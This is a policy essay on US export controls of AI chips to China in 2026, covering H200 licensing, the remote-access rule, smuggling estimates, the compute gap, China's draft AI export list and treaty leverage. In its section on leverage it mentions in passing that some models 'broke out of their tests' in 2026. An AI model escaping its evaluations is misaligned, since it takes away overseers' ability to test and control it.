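Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report, adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At roughly $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, far more than the quarter's sales, so Nvidia had perhaps not yet counted most of them as sold. By November, Beijing was limiting legal H200 imports more tightly than Washington was.

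American officials had approved large exports of AI chips to China. On 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips. The records showed requests to sell China 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, some for companies that the Pentagon classes as linked to the Chinese military (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). If all 879,000 were H200s, they could carry out about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, each lasting 100 days. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the export-control bureau had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

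### The rule issued before Shenzhen

On 16 November, as Trump left for Shenzhen, the Commerce Department finally replaced the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. This is unusual for a Commerce regulation and suggests that the White House no longer trusted the department to close the gap. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Since 2024, American investigators had been looking into whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which summarises a CNN report.

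The rule mainly targets chip rental. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million for the chips serving such customers, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that work together count as one, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

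A site just below the threshold could train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months, but would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese developer could get the same computing power as 29,000 H100s by renting from some 40 unconnected sites, but using them together would be very inefficient without fast links between them.

The exemptions may be a bigger weakness. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba, an online retailer, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also build leading AI models. Officials would have to find out whether the chips in a foreign data centre were being used for recommendations or for those models, and an AI treaty would face the same verification problem.

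The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, though it exempts many shipments to American-owned companies there. It formally removes the export classification for model weights, which was the only export rule written for them. The removal came five months after the government used export controls to take Fable offline.

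The House has twice passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the United States clearer authority over cloud services. The first version stalled in the Senate, and industry groups and foreign governments dislike how broad that authority would be (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Other bills include the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips (American Action Forum).

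### Smuggling

No customs office counts smuggled chips, so the number has to be estimated. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist drew heavily on press reports of particular deals and had to judge how much of the trade reporters missed. The estimate depends heavily on that judgement. For example, if reporters had documented 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 if that was half the trade and 500,000 if it was a tenth.

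Court cases provide firmer numbers but cover only schemes that were detected. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for auditors to count.

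That allegation suggests that verifying an AI treaty by counting chips would be difficult. An inspector has to open the box or test the chip, and the American government has had few people to send. Grunewald and Fist noted that a single export-control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia.

Huawei may have gained more from deceiving a manufacturer than from smuggling finished chips. It reportedly got TSMC to make more than two million processor dies for its Ascend AI chips by ordering them through another company. Officials have since made chip factories check more carefully who designed a chip and what it is for.

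### How far behind China is

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

A comparison of two data centres is limited evidence about two countries, partly because Chinese companies also use smaller sites, chips rented abroad and smuggled chips. But it is consistent with the testimony David Feith of the Hudson Institute gave in June that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's, in significant part because of the controls.

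Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in computing power would suggest. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a developer with a fourteenth of a rival's computing power would need about 18 months to match the rival's result. Epoch AI earlier found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, which is consistent with Amodei's estimate.

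One likely reason is that a single training run doesn't need a cluster as large as xAI's Colossus. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which 29,000 H100s can perform, and even the lower estimates of smuggling add up to nearly that many chips over a few years. Distilling American models has also helped Chinese developers, who publish and share many of their methods. The chip shortage probably hurts them more when they want to run many experiments at once or serve millions of customers. Those uses may matter more if AI systems come to do most of the research, because thousands of automated researchers would need chips to run on.

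The gap in computing power is good evidence that the controls, together with the limits of Chinese manufacturing, have kept chips scarce in China. It is much weaker evidence that the controls have delayed a dangerous capability by more than a few months, because nobody can observe how well Chinese laboratories would have done with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

Huawei's chips are also becoming more useful. In December 2026 TechNode reported that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. This frees DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for training. But running a small model is easier than training a large one, so it doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for frontier models.

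### China's own list

China has begun to build its own controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American order against Fable did block remote use, cutting off people who never received the weights.

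The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

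Strict use of the licences could stop a Chinese company from releasing a model that helped people make weapons. Officials could just as easily use the licences to keep valuable technology at home or to respond to American controls. Like the American rules, the draft does not restrict what a developer trains inside the country.

### Leverage and mistrust

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the chip controls are about advanced AI rather than semiconductors. That is right, but the controls only address who has advanced AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, praised the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Colossus 2 and the models that broke out of their tests in 2026 were built while the controls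 were in force, but none of the chip rules applied to them.

A lead could still make the leader safer, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. But the leader has to choose to use the lead for safety, and about the largest example of this so far is a six-week delay in one company's training.

Supporters of the controls also see them as leverage. Because China wants the chips, Washington could offer them in exchange for limits on training and inspections to verify those limits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on a similar offer. There is evidence that the controls can be traded. According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington lifted licence requirements on chip-design software in July 2025 after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. The United States has also allowed sales of the H20 and H200 to China in exchange for a share of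 the revenue. It has not publicly offered to relax a chip control in return for a limit on dangerous AI, and each concession it makes for magnets or money leaves it with less to offer for such a limit.

The opposing argument is that the controls destroy the trust an agreement would need. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and said such measures ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi, yet Ng described hand-holding and a brief hug, and the two leaders kept talking although they didn't resolve the chip dispute. The controls evidently don't prevent meetings, but an agreement to slow down needs much more trust, and the controls give China grounds to see such an agreement as a way to keep it behind.

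Critics add that the controls push China to make its own chips. China had already set out in 2014, long before the first AI chip rule, to build a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030, but the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei even though its chips were worse. Beijing now adds to the pressure by blocking chips that Washington has approved. This complicates the leverage argument, because the United States can get little in return for chips that China refuses to buy. But companies such as ByteDance and Tencent still want the chips, so Beijing might allow the purchases if the supply were large and dependable.

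The controls probably provide some leverage, but it is probably shrinking. Chinese substitutes may cause a bigger problem later by making an agreement on AI harder to verify. Verification would be easiest while nearly all advanced chips come from TSMC and carry Nvidia's serial numbers. A chip registry can't rely on either company's records for chips that SMIC makes for Huawei, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

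The American government already does much of what a limit on frontier training would require. It scores chips, adds up the scores across linked data centres, and requires operators to apply for a licence above a set threshold. The same method would work for Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but export law doesn't cover an American company using its own chips within the United States.
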